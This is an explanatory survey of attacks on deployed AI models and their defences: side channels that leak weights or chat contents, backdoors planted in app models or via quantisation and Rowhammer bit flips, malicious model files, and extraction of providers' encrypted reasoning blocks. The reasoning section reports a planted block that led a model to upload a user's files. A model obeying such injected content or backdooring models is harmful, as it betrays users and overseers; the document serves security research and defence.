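Side channels matter more when a TEE protects the memory. As the attacks on server memory showed, repeatable encryption turns the same value in the same place into the same ciphertext each time. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these repetitions to steal a model's functionality. The attacker controls the machine that hosts the TEE and records the ciphertexts that the model writes while it runs. A hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another, then uses the patterns in these ciphertexts to generate the weights of a working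 copy. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's structure or have any valid inputs.

In tests that generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, the copies were not exact but scored between 77% and 97% on the models' tasks. Yuan and colleagues add that the recovered weights can help an attacker extract training data, or find which bits in memory to flip to damage the model.

A TEE can also leak through the pattern of memory that a program uses. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) examined Intel's SGX, where the operating system manages a protected program's memory and can see which parts the program accesses. Some activation functions run different code for different ranges of numbers. For example, if a neuron multiplies its input by a secret weight and runs different code once the result passes 1, an attacker can raise the input until he sees the change. If that happens at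 4, the weight is 0.25. The actual attack recovered all the weights in the first layer with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight. The first layer is only part of the model, but the attack required no probe and no access to the output probabilities.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Chat assistants usually send their answers one token at a time so customers can start reading early. Encryption hides the characters but not how many there are. If an assistant writes "Your test was positive", sends each word with the space before it as one token, and adds 100 bytes of fixed overhead to each packet, the packets will be 104, 105, 104 and 109 bytes long.

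| Token | Characters | Packet size |
|---|---|---|
| Your | 4 | 104 |
| test | 5 | 105 |
| was | 4 | 104 |
| positive | 9 | 109 |

An eavesdropper subtracts the overhead and gets the lengths 4, 5, 4, 9. These alone don't identify the sentence, since "Your bank has declined" gives the same lengths. But most sequences of words with these lengths make no sense, and the surrounding sentences rule out many of the others.

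In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct text from sequences of token lengths. They gave it the surrounding sentences as context and tuned it on the writing style of the assistant under attack, which tends to repeat phrases. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. The team demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, in the browser and through an API, and found the same leak at many other companies.

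This is much closer to a practical attack than the work with probes, because the eavesdropper only needs to see the traffic, as an internet provider or Wi-Fi operator can, and the services were real products. But an eavesdropper who reconstructs 29% of the answers may not know which reconstructions are correct.

Sending several tokens in one packet would help hide the length of each one. With two at a time, the example gives packets of 109 and 113 bytes, and the eavesdropper no longer knows where one word ends and the next begins. *Whisper Leak* (2025), from Microsoft, shows that this is not enough to hide the topic of a conversation. Its attack trains a classifier on the sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between them to estimate the topic of the customer's prompt, without trying to recover the words, and it also worked on services that group their tokens.

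The danger of such a classifier depends on how rare the topic is. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is about a banned political movement, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among a million conversations, it would flag 95 correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A government looking for suspects could set a stricter threshold. If the classifier then caught only 10 of the 100 relevant conversations but wrongly flagged just one in a million of the others, about 10 of its 11 flags would be correct. An eavesdropper who can watch everyone might accept missing 90% of the targets. High accuracy on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would be useful for surveillance, and the false alarm rate matters far more.

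### Leaks from faster answers

Methods that make language models faster can leak information too. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Several tokens arrive together when the predictions are right, but the text slows down when the large model has to replace them. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than unusual text, and an eavesdropper can see the difference without decrypting the traffic.

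*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) used such timing differences to predict the topic of a conversation and, in more restricted settings, the exact message. A restricted setting might be one where the user chooses from a short list of likely messages, because telling a few possibilities apart takes much less information than reconstructing free text.

*Whisper Leak* also lists earlier attacks based on the total time an answer takes and on shared caches, which store work done on earlier prompts. If a server has already processed a document for one customer, it can more quickly answer another prompt that begins with the same document. A second customer can therefore guess the opening of someone else's prompt, send it, and check whether the answer starts unusually quickly. The attacker needs only an account on the same service and doesn't have to watch any traffic.

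### Masking, padding and what they cost

Masking is the main defence against attacks that measure power use or radiation. It splits each secret value into two random shares, as multi-party computation does, and picks new shares every time, so the power used for either share alone doesn't correlate with the secret value. The chip has to do the multiplications for both shares, which at least doubles that work, and steps such as ReLU add even more overhead. An attacker can still attack by combining measurements of both shares, a standard method against masked ciphers, but this usually takes many more traces.

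Another option is shuffling, which changes the order of the multiplications each time so that the attacker doesn't know which weight each part of the trace corresponds to. BarraCUDA warns that masking and shuffling slow the model down, which may make them unsuitable for a drone or a car. It also suggests a defence for 16-bit weights that slows the model less. If the chip starts each sum with the secret bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to about 4 billion.

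Metal shielding would stop an attacker with an antenna across the room but not an owner who can open the case. Nvidia acknowledged BarraCUDA's findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, but a company that sells cameras to the public cannot do that. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, which were designed without it.

Constant-time code removes leaks from timing and memory use by running the same steps whatever the data. If an activation function has a short and a long calculation, the program always does both and then picks the right result, so every input takes as long as the slowest. Cryptographic libraries have worked this way for years. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* argues that machine-learning libraries need similar care, now that weights can be as sensitive as keys.

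Padding is the obvious defence for network traffic. If the assistant in the example padded every token to 20 characters, all four packets would be 120 bytes long and the eavesdropper would learn nothing from their sizes. The total would rise by 14%, from 422 to 480 bytes. The increase is small because fixed overhead already makes up most of each packet. Random padding adds about as many bytes but hides less, because some of the original pattern remains.

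Neither kind hides the number of packets or the pauses between them. A provider could group more tokens together, but the text would appear in bursts. It could also release tokens at a fixed pace, which would give up some of the speed gained from speculative decoding. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the most. At 50 tokens per second, though, a customer would wait ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer, and the eavesdropper would still learn its approximate length.

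## Experiments in altering deployed models

Besides copying a model or spying on its users, attackers can change a model that people go on using, so that it fails or gives the answers they want. They can alter the file inside an app, swap the file on its way to the user, or change the weights in memory while the model runs. Each place needs its own defence, because a check on the file can't detect a change made later.

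### An extra branch in an app's model

Attackers usually plant a backdoor during training, but apps contain compiled models, which ordinary tools cannot train further. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) inserted a backdoor by adding to the model instead of retraining it. Their tool converts the compiled file back into a graph of the model's calculations, adds a second path from input to output without changing the original weights, and compiles the result.

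The second path contains a small network, the trigger detector, which looks for an object of the attacker's choosing in the picture. An ordinary program would then use an "if" statement to pick an answer. Neural networks have no such statement, so DeepPayload builds one from arithmetic. It turns the detector's result into a number m, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and calculates

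output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 for a picture of a cat, and the attacker wants to raise it to 0.99. Without the trigger, the output is still 0 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. With the trigger, it is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.99.

The team trained detectors for three triggers, starting from five photographs of each, and tested them on pictures taken by 30 people.

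| Trigger | Share of triggers detected | Share of all pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The detector recognized the trigger in 89.3% of the pictures that contained it, and an attacker could raise that rate by controlling the object's size, angle and lighting. The paper's summary gives the rate as 93.5%, but that figure also counts pictures without the trigger that the detector correctly ignored. Adding the branch to five well-known image models reduced their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and delayed each answer by less than 2 milliseconds.

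The team then searched 43,507 apps from Google Play, found 116 with models in TensorFlow's formats, and tried to put an altered model into each. In 54 of them (47%), the app still ran without crashing, but this does not show that the trigger worked in every one. The 54 included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. A traffic-sign app mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a no-stopping sign. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that detect when someone has rebuilt them. Most of the others failed because the tool did not support the model's format or type of input, which an attacker could fix.

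The researchers altered apps on their own equipment. To harm other people, an attacker must either persuade them to install the altered app or find a way to replace the model on their phones. *DeepPayload* points out that an attacker might intercept a model that the app downloads, or use a malicious app to overwrite one kept in shared storage. It does not measure how often either method would work.

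### Changes hidden in the weights

Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *MalModel*, hid an ordinary malicious program in a model's weights. A 32-bit weight takes up four bytes, and the last ones hold only its least significant digits. If a weight is 0.75, replacing its last byte can raise it to at most about 0.750015, and replacing the last two can raise it to at most about 0.754. Replacing three could change it to anything from 0.5 to just under 2, so MalModel replaces only as many bytes per weight as are needed to fit the hidden program.

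In one test, hiding a 2.09-megabyte program in a 4.73-megabyte model reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.4%. The attack worked on 24 of 58 Google Play apps with on-device models (41%), and the hidden programs could read text messages and take screenshots. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps and had also missed all of those altered by DeepPayload.

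Because weights cannot run by themselves, the attacker must also add code to the app to reassemble the hidden program and start it. Anyone who can add code to an app can do harm without a model, so MalModel is mainly a way to get malware past scanners. A scanner could look for the added code instead.

TYPHON, an attack described by Huang and colleagues, rewrites selected weights without changing the model's structure. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that earlier attacks of this kind relied heavily on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the result. The usual model formats on phones do not supply gradients, so TYPHON makes the file editable and calculates the new weights directly, as the watermarking tool THEMIS does. The attack can make the model less accurate or plant a backdoor.

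THEMIS worked on most of the apps its team tried, so many other apps are probably open to this kind of tampering. The hard part for the attacker is finding the few weights that produce the behaviour he wants without disturbing the rest.

### Backdoors that wait for compression

Developers often compress a model for phones with int-8 quantisation, which stores each weight as one of 256 whole numbers multiplied by a fixed step. This rounding changes most weights slightly. An attacker who supplies the original model can choose its weights so that these small errors add up to a backdoor.

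In a simplified example, a neuron has three weights, the trigger sets all three of its inputs to 10, and compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1.

| Version | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Total with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.52 | 0 |
| Compressed | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the next layer reacts to any total above 0.5, the trigger works only in the compressed version. Huang and colleagues credit Ma and colleagues with the first such attack on phone models. The attack used the errors introduced by standard int-8 compression, and the backdoor was undetectable in the full-precision model.

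Developers who test only the original model will therefore find nothing wrong. Comparing the file with the supplier's copy doesn't help either, because nobody has tampered with it, and developers activate the backdoor themselves when they compress the model. They have to test the compressed version that they ship. Even then, *DeepPayload* notes that existing methods for finding backdoors need further training or a large set of test inputs, which makes them poorly suited to finished app models.

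### Checks inside the app

The simplest defence against a swapped file is to compare hashes. The developer computes the hash of the genuine model and stores it in the app, which hashes the file again before loading it. This catches any change, whether it adds a branch, hides a program or rewrites one weight. MMGuard adds such a check to Android apps automatically and makes the model depend on a key derived from the app's signature.

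Checking the model against a stored hash works well when the app is genuine and only the model has changed, as when malware overwrites a file in shared storage. But an attacker who rebuilds the app can delete the check or replace the stored hash with that of their own model. Huang and colleagues make the same objection to MMGuard, because its checks run in code that an attacker can reverse-engineer and modify. The checks that stopped DeepPayload in 34 apps have this weakness too, although removing them takes work that an attacker would have to repeat for each design.

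The user's best protection against a rebuilt app is to install the genuine one from its developer or an official store.

### Model files that run code

Developers often get the public models they build on from a site such as Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and upload the result under a similar name. People also publish compressed copies of popular models for others to use, so an unfamiliar uploader doesn't necessarily arouse suspicion.

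Some model files can do harm as soon as they are loaded. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. Loading a stranger's model can therefore run a program with access to whatever files and passwords the user can reach.

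In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face. Each contained code that connected to a remote machine and let its operator control the victim's computer. The files were deliberately broken, but a loader carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious part ran before the loader reached the error. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the files, and the site removed them within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than a working campaign. The case provides no evidence of how many people such files have harmed.

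A safer file format removes this danger more reliably than a scanner. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a short description of their names, sizes and types, so loading the file runs no code. PyTorch also changed its loader in 2025 to rebuild only approved kinds of object by default. Neither measure detects a backdoor in the weights. A model altered as in TYPHON contains only numbers, so safetensors would store it unchanged.

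### Signing a model

Publishers of public models can sign them too, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a tool for this. A large model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one and signs a list of the hashes. It stores the signature in a separate file and does not change the model.

Suppose a model consists of a weights file, a vocabulary and a settings file, and its publisher signs a list of their hashes. If an attacker changes one weight, the hash of the weights file no longer matches the list. If the attacker also corrects the list, the signature no longer matches, and making a valid one requires the publisher's key. Because the list covers every file in the folder, the recipient can also detect a swapped vocabulary, which could change the model's answers without any change to the weights.

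The publisher can hold the signing key in the usual way and keep it secret for years, or the OpenSSF tool can use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account. Sigstore then certifies a temporary key for that identity and records the signature in a public log. The publisher discards the key after use, so it cannot be stolen later. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign models in the publisher's name until somebody notices the unexpected entry in the log.

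The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can sign an altered model with his own key, and a program that accepts any valid signature will accept it. Even a signature from the right publisher proves only where the model came from. It will still be valid if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data or built it on someone else's backdoored model.

### How repeated access flips a bit

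Hashes and signatures protect a model until the computer loads it. After that, an attacker may be able to change the copy in memory without changing the file.

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program reads the same row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write.

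The effect has become easier to produce as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed fell from 139,000 in an older type of computer memory to 4,800 in a newer type used in mobile devices. Manufacturers responded by making memory track the most frequently used rows and refresh their neighbours early. But the tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers add decoy rows. On the graphics card in *GPUHammer*, patterns caused bit flips only when they used 17 or more rows.

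### One flip that ruins a model

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary positive numbers, its value is

2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The number 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0, so its value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the exponent's top bit makes it 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead changes the value to about 0.5005.

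Most weights in a trained network are small, so the top bit of a weight's exponent is nearly always 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies any ordinary weight below 1 by 65,536. A single weight changed this way can outweigh everything else its layer calculates.

*GPUHammer* tested this on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers turned off the card's error correction and found eight bits they could flip. They tried four of these on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four fell on a weight's top exponent bit, and the table shows the results for one of them.

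| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The models chose among 1,000 labels, so random guessing would have scored about 0.1%. The other two flips were in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

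These are the worst results of 50 attempts per model, each of which placed a different weight on the weak memory cell. With the flip shown in the table, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy, so reporting only the worst results makes little difference here. The attack's requirements matter more. The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, alternating with the victim's programs. The victim also had to use memory-management software that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker steer the model onto the weak cell. Nvidia's confidential computing mode gives each customer a whole card, which rules out sharing one with an attacker.

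The researchers found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory. They could not determine why.

### One flip that plants a backdoor

A ruined model is easy to notice, so a patient attacker would prefer to insert a backdoor. This used to require flipping many bits, and most researchers only simulated the flips. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) reported the first complete backdoor attack on real hardware.

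Each additional bit that an attacker must flip makes the attack much harder. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a finding that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ between devices. A given bit of the model therefore has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing on a vulnerable cell. If the positions are independent, two given bits both land on vulnerable cells once in 4 million placements, and ten given bits once in about 10³³.

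Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one. Their method, OneFlip, works on models with 32-bit weights, which have eight exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit would wreck the model, while flipping a fraction bit would change too little. OneFlip therefore looks for a positive weight whose top exponent bit is 0 and that has exactly one 0 among the other seven exponent bits, then changes that second 0 to 1. This always raises the weight to between 1 and 2. For example, 0.1 becomes 1.6.

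The attacker alters the weight first, then designs a trigger to suit it. Suppose the weight adds to the score for "aeroplane" and the attacker has raised it from 0.1 to 1.6. With an ordinary picture, the weight's input is 0.2, so its contribution to the score rises only from 0.02 to 0.32. The attacker calculates a faint pattern that raises the input to 20. The contribution is then 32 instead of 2, which may be enough to outweigh every other label.

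The team tested OneFlip on four model designs and four image datasets. On average, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.6% of pictures with the trigger, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.06%. The news report *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip* lists the test hardware as 16 gigabytes of Samsung DDR3 memory and 8 gigabytes of Hynix DDR4. Both are older types of ordinary computer memory, so the result does not show that the same backdoor would work on a graphics card.

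According to the OneFlip team's presentation, the attacker must know the model's weights, have a few normal inputs and run a program on the same machine. The first condition is easy to meet for an open model or one copied from an app. *ROBBIN* notes that hammering can also flip vulnerable bits other than the chosen one. If one of these is a sign or exponent bit, the model may fail outright and reveal the attack. An attack that works in simulation with one perfectly placed flip may therefore do much worse on real memory.

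### Error-correcting memory and repeated checks

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data so the hardware can repair any single flipped bit. It would have stopped the *GPUHammer* attack. On the A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%, so some customers leave it off. Nvidia recommends turning it on as the main defence against Rowhammer.

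In September 2026, largely the same team showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) that this is no longer enough. They found that earlier attacks had wasted much of their effort on decoy rows. They learned when the memory refreshes suspicious rows and concentrated on the rows next to the target at other times. On the A6000 with ECC off, this raised the number of bit flips per gigabyte from 16 in *GPUHammer* to more than 114,000. An A5000 had more than 377,000.

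With so many flips, several sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. ECC can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and it can miss three. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an unrepairable error about once an hour. Each one stops all work on the card until someone resets it, so an attacker can keep interrupting a service. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting such an error, and programs can use the corrupted data during that time. The team exploited both this delay and the undetected errors to gain administrator rights on the computer.

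*GPUThor* used ECC-protected memory to attack the machine rather than a model's accuracy, but anyone with administrator access can generally copy or replace any model on an unprotected machine. The four cards tested are all from one generation and use the same type of memory, so the results may not apply to the chips that run the largest language models.

A service can also check its weights in memory repeatedly instead of only when it loads them. Each check takes time, and a model altered between checks may give wrong answers until the next one. Where a TEE already verifies a graphics chip's calculations, as in Slalom, that verification would also expose a flipped bit in the weights.

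Checking a model's weights does not protect the software that runs them. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) degraded a model by flipping a bit in that software, without changing any weights. Their attack evaded all known defences because they examined only the model.

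## Tests of live services: encrypted reasoning sent to customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return their models' hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks. In 2026, researchers read such blocks without the key, because the provider's own models could open them and some would output the contents.

### Why providers hide reasoning and still send it out

Reasoning is good material for training a rival model, and it may also contain information that the provider wants to keep from customers. Developers train models to leave dangerous details out of their answers, but may avoid training them not to think about those details, because a model could then learn to disguise its reasoning from the people who monitor it. Customers can often get a summary of the reasoning instead. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a separate model writes the summary.

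A model needs its earlier reasoning when a task takes more than one request. Suppose a travel company's assistant decides to compare three flights and needs the company's program to look up the prices. The program sends them in a second request. Without its reasoning from the first request, the model would have to work out again what it was comparing and why.

In a stateless API, the customer's program keeps the conversation, including the encrypted reasoning, and sends all of it with each request. The provider could store the reasoning instead, but would have to do so for every unfinished conversation, and some customers use a mode in which the provider keeps none of their data.

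### What authenticated encryption checks

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that the blocks use authenticated encryption. This hides the content and adds a tag, a value that the provider computes from the encrypted content with a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute the right tag for an altered block, so the server detects any change. The tag can also cover unencrypted facts, called associated data, such as which account the block belongs to. The server can't use the tag to check any fact that the provider leaves out.

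As a simplified example, suppose an encrypted block is the number 12, made for account 4, and the provider's secret numbers are 5, 7 and 20. One scheme computes the tag as 5 × block + 20, modulo 101. Another includes the account and computes the tag as 5 × block + 7 × account + 20, modulo 101. When a block comes back, the server recomputes the tag and compares it with the attached tag.

| What the tag covers | Tag attached to the block | Recomputed if someone changes the block to 13 | Recomputed if account 9 sends the original |
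|---|---|---|---|
| The block | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| The block and the account | 7 | 12 | 42 |

Both schemes reject the altered block, but only the second rejects the original block when it comes from the wrong account. Likewise, unless the provider also checks that a block belongs to the current conversation and model, a genuine block will work in any conversation and with any model that has the key.

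### Blocks that worked for anyone

No provider had published the details of its scheme by July 2026, so researchers had to infer them from outside. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green described an early attempt in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published on Cryptography Engineering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected any block of encrypted reasoning he had altered, but they accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different conversation or from a different account. He concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers.

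A server might accept a block without the model using it, so Green had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then sent the resulting block from another account. The new answer included the number, although nothing else in the conversation mentioned it. But when he told the first model to keep the number secret, the second mostly kept it secret too. Green could show that blocks worked across accounts, but he could not reliably read them.

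Panfilov and colleagues gave a strong model's block of encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider and got the weaker model to write out the contents. Providers give their strongest models the most training in refusing to reveal their reasoning, and may also screen requests and answers for attempts to extract it. Their cheaper models could open the same blocks but often have weaker defences. A provider that looked for suspicious requests only at the strong model would have missed the attack, because the team never asked that model to reveal anything.

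The paper's summary calls the blocks fully interchangeable between a provider's models. The detailed results, from early July 2026, are more mixed:

- At Anthropic, every model tested could read every other model's blocks, with one exception. Only Fable 5, the strongest of them, could read Fable 5's blocks.
- At OpenAI, the three GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of older models. The older models could not read blocks from GPT-5.6.
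- At Google, every Gemini model tested could read every other model's blocks.

Anthropic had already protected its strongest model from this attack. OpenAI's rule stopped older generations of models from reading encrypted reasoning blocks produced by newer ones, but the cheapest GPT-5.6 model could still read blocks from the most capable GPT-5.6 model.

### How faithful the copies were

The researchers had no original reasoning to compare their copies with, so they compared lengths. They ran models from all three providers on 120 programming problems and extracted the reasoning. APIs report how many tokens of reasoning a model produced, because customers pay for them. The researchers compared this figure with the number of tokens the API counted when they sent the extracted reasoning back as ordinary text to the same model.

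Panfilov and colleagues report in a summary of their work that the median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the copies were within 5% of the original length. The copies were about five times as long as the summaries customers normally see.

Matching lengths make it unlikely that the weaker model was summarising or had stopped early, but a copy can match in length and still contain errors. "The answer is 12" and "the answer is 17" may have the same number of tokens, so a copy with one such mistake would still get a perfect score. The recovered text also contained credentials that appeared nowhere in the visible conversation and that a model would be unlikely to invent. Together, these results are good evidence that the copies were mostly accurate, but only the providers could check them word for word.

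The team estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks of reasoning, each 12,000 tokens long, would cost only about $720 with one of Anthropic's cheaper models. They used some of the recovered text to look for signs that the developers of the Kimi and GLM models had trained on Claude's reasoning.

### Secrets in published transcripts

Someone who found another customer's blocks could read them the same way. Programmers often publish records of what an AI agent did, for example to let others repeat an experiment. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 blocks in them. They report finding 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 items of personal data.

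Those totals include tests in which an agent worked for an invented person with an invented passport and payment card. The items found in real users' sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses. A language model labelled the items, so some may be misclassified. About 0.3% of the blocks contained a leak, but because each session has many blocks, 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one item.

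Of the 704 items that came from real sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation and could have been found without decoding anything. The other 64 were only in the hidden reasoning. Some users had probably deleted a secret from the visible text before publishing it, without knowing that the encrypted block held another copy. Asking an agent to remove keys from a project could itself leak them, because the agent would list each key in its reasoning.

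Users can't read an encrypted block, so they can't find and remove a password inside it. The only safe option is to delete the whole block before sharing a transcript. Anyone who has already shared a transcript with the block included should assume that everything the agent saw is exposed, and replace any passwords and keys.

An attacker could also plant a block in a transcript and wait for someone else to resume the session. In one test, the planted block contained an instruction to send presentations to an outside server. When the team asked a model for a script to add a closing slide, the script added the slide and also uploaded the file. The model had treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning, and the visible conversation contained no trace of it.

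### Proposed repairs

Panfilov and colleagues suggest several repairs, most of which would take something away from ordinary customers.

| Repair | What it would prevent | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning on the server and send the customer only a random reference | Customers holding blocks at all | More storage and a more complicated API |
| Include the account in the tag | Use of other people's blocks | Attackers can still use their own |
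| Include the conversation in the tag | Use of a single block in a new conversation | Editing or shortening a conversation may invalidate its blocks |
| Let only the same model version read a block | Use of a weaker model to read it | Customers lose the reasoning when they switch models |
| Stop accepting the old keys | Reading of blocks already published | Customers can't resume old sessions unless the provider reissues the blocks |
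| Train models to refuse to copy out reasoning | Some attempts at persuasion | Refusals sometimes fail |

To tie each tag to the conversation, they propose a chain in which the tag depends on the account, the session and the previous block. An attacker could not use the third block of a conversation alone but could still replay the whole conversation in order, so the chain makes extraction harder without ruling it out. They also suggest never accepting the same block twice. That is hard to reconcile with a stateless API, where an ordinary customer resends every earlier block with each new message.

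In May, OpenAI had told Green that it could not reproduce his results. Anthropic saw no security implications in them, but said it might warn developers to be more careful. All three providers acknowledged the report by Panfilov and colleagues, and by August 2026 the published attacks no longer worked. According to the team, the providers had tightened their checks, for example by tying a block to its session and model. For OpenAI and Google, the team infers this from the failure of the attacks, and other variants might still work. Anthropic has described its own fix in detail.

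### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic calls the encrypted blocks "thinking blocks" and its fix "preserved thinking". When a customer sends a block back, the API now checks that everything before it is the same as when the model produced it. This includes the earlier messages, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the list of tools the model can use. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could otherwise edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

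Each block also records the one before it. Suppose a customer sends three messages, and the model produces block A after the first, B after the second and C after the third.

| What the customer's program changes | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fourth message | valid | valid | valid |
| Edits the second message | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Edits the system prompt | invalid | invalid | invalid |
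| Removes block A | removed | valid | valid |
| Removes block B | valid | removed | invalid |

If a block fails, the API rejects the request by default. The developer can set the API to drop failed blocks instead, and the model then answers without that part of its reasoning.

A separate check restricts blocks from some models to the account that created them and other accounts in the same organisation. If any other account sends such a block, the API drops it and continues with the request. This protects people who publish a transcript by mistake and hampers a distiller who moves collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

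| Model | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Block tied to its account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | all | yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | those created on or after 31 August 2026 | yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | those created on or after 31 August 2026 | no |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. The conversation check still does not apply to older accounts on four of the six models, including Opus 5.5. *Thinking* also lists Mythos 5.1 among the models with preserved thinking.

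Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are versions of the same underlying model, and that Fable, the widely available one, has stricter safeguards. Only these two can read each other's blocks. Some Fable and Mythos models can read Opus 5.5's blocks, but the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cannot. Reasoning from the newest models can therefore move to a stronger model but not a weaker one, which closes the route that Panfilov and colleagues used.

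### What it costs honest developers

Many programs edit earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. Anthropic gives several examples:

- A program puts the current time in the system prompt and updates it with each request, which invalidates every block in the conversation.
- A program adds a temporary reminder for the model and deletes it next time, so that reminders don't pile up.
- A long conversation no longer fits, so the program replaces the oldest messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones. The recent blocks fail because the messages before them have changed.
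- A message links to an image that changes, such as the latest screenshot. The API checks the image itself, so the same link can fail the next time.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by only ever adding to a conversation, for example by putting the new time in a new message. For the long conversation, they can summarise all of it and start afresh, or let Anthropic's servers shorten it. Anthropic still labels its shortening service and its feature for changing tools during a conversation as beta.

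Dropping the failed blocks keeps an old program running, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap and warns that it can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. Moving from Fable 5.2 to a cheaper model partway through a task also loses the reasoning so far. A researcher who resumes somebody else's published session loses that reasoning too if the blocks are tied to the original account.

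Keeping the beginning of a conversation unchanged does make it cheaper and faster to process, because the server can reuse its earlier work. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

### What a model can still repeat

A customer can pass all of these checks by staying in the original conversation, with the same account and model, and asking the model to repeat its earlier reasoning. The model has to be able to read that reasoning to use it, so whether it reveals it depends on its training and the provider's filters. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call the blocks "semi-hidden" at best, however good the encryption is.

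This is still harder than the published attack, because the customer has to persuade the well-defended model itself. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning. But these refusals come from training, and people have often found ways around such training.

Keeping the reasoning on the server would not reliably prevent extraction either, although it would according to the paper. The model would still read the stored reasoning when it continued the conversation, and could repeat it. Deleting the reasoning after each answer would leave nothing for a later message to extract. Some Qwen models offer that option, but they then have to start their reasoning afresh each time.

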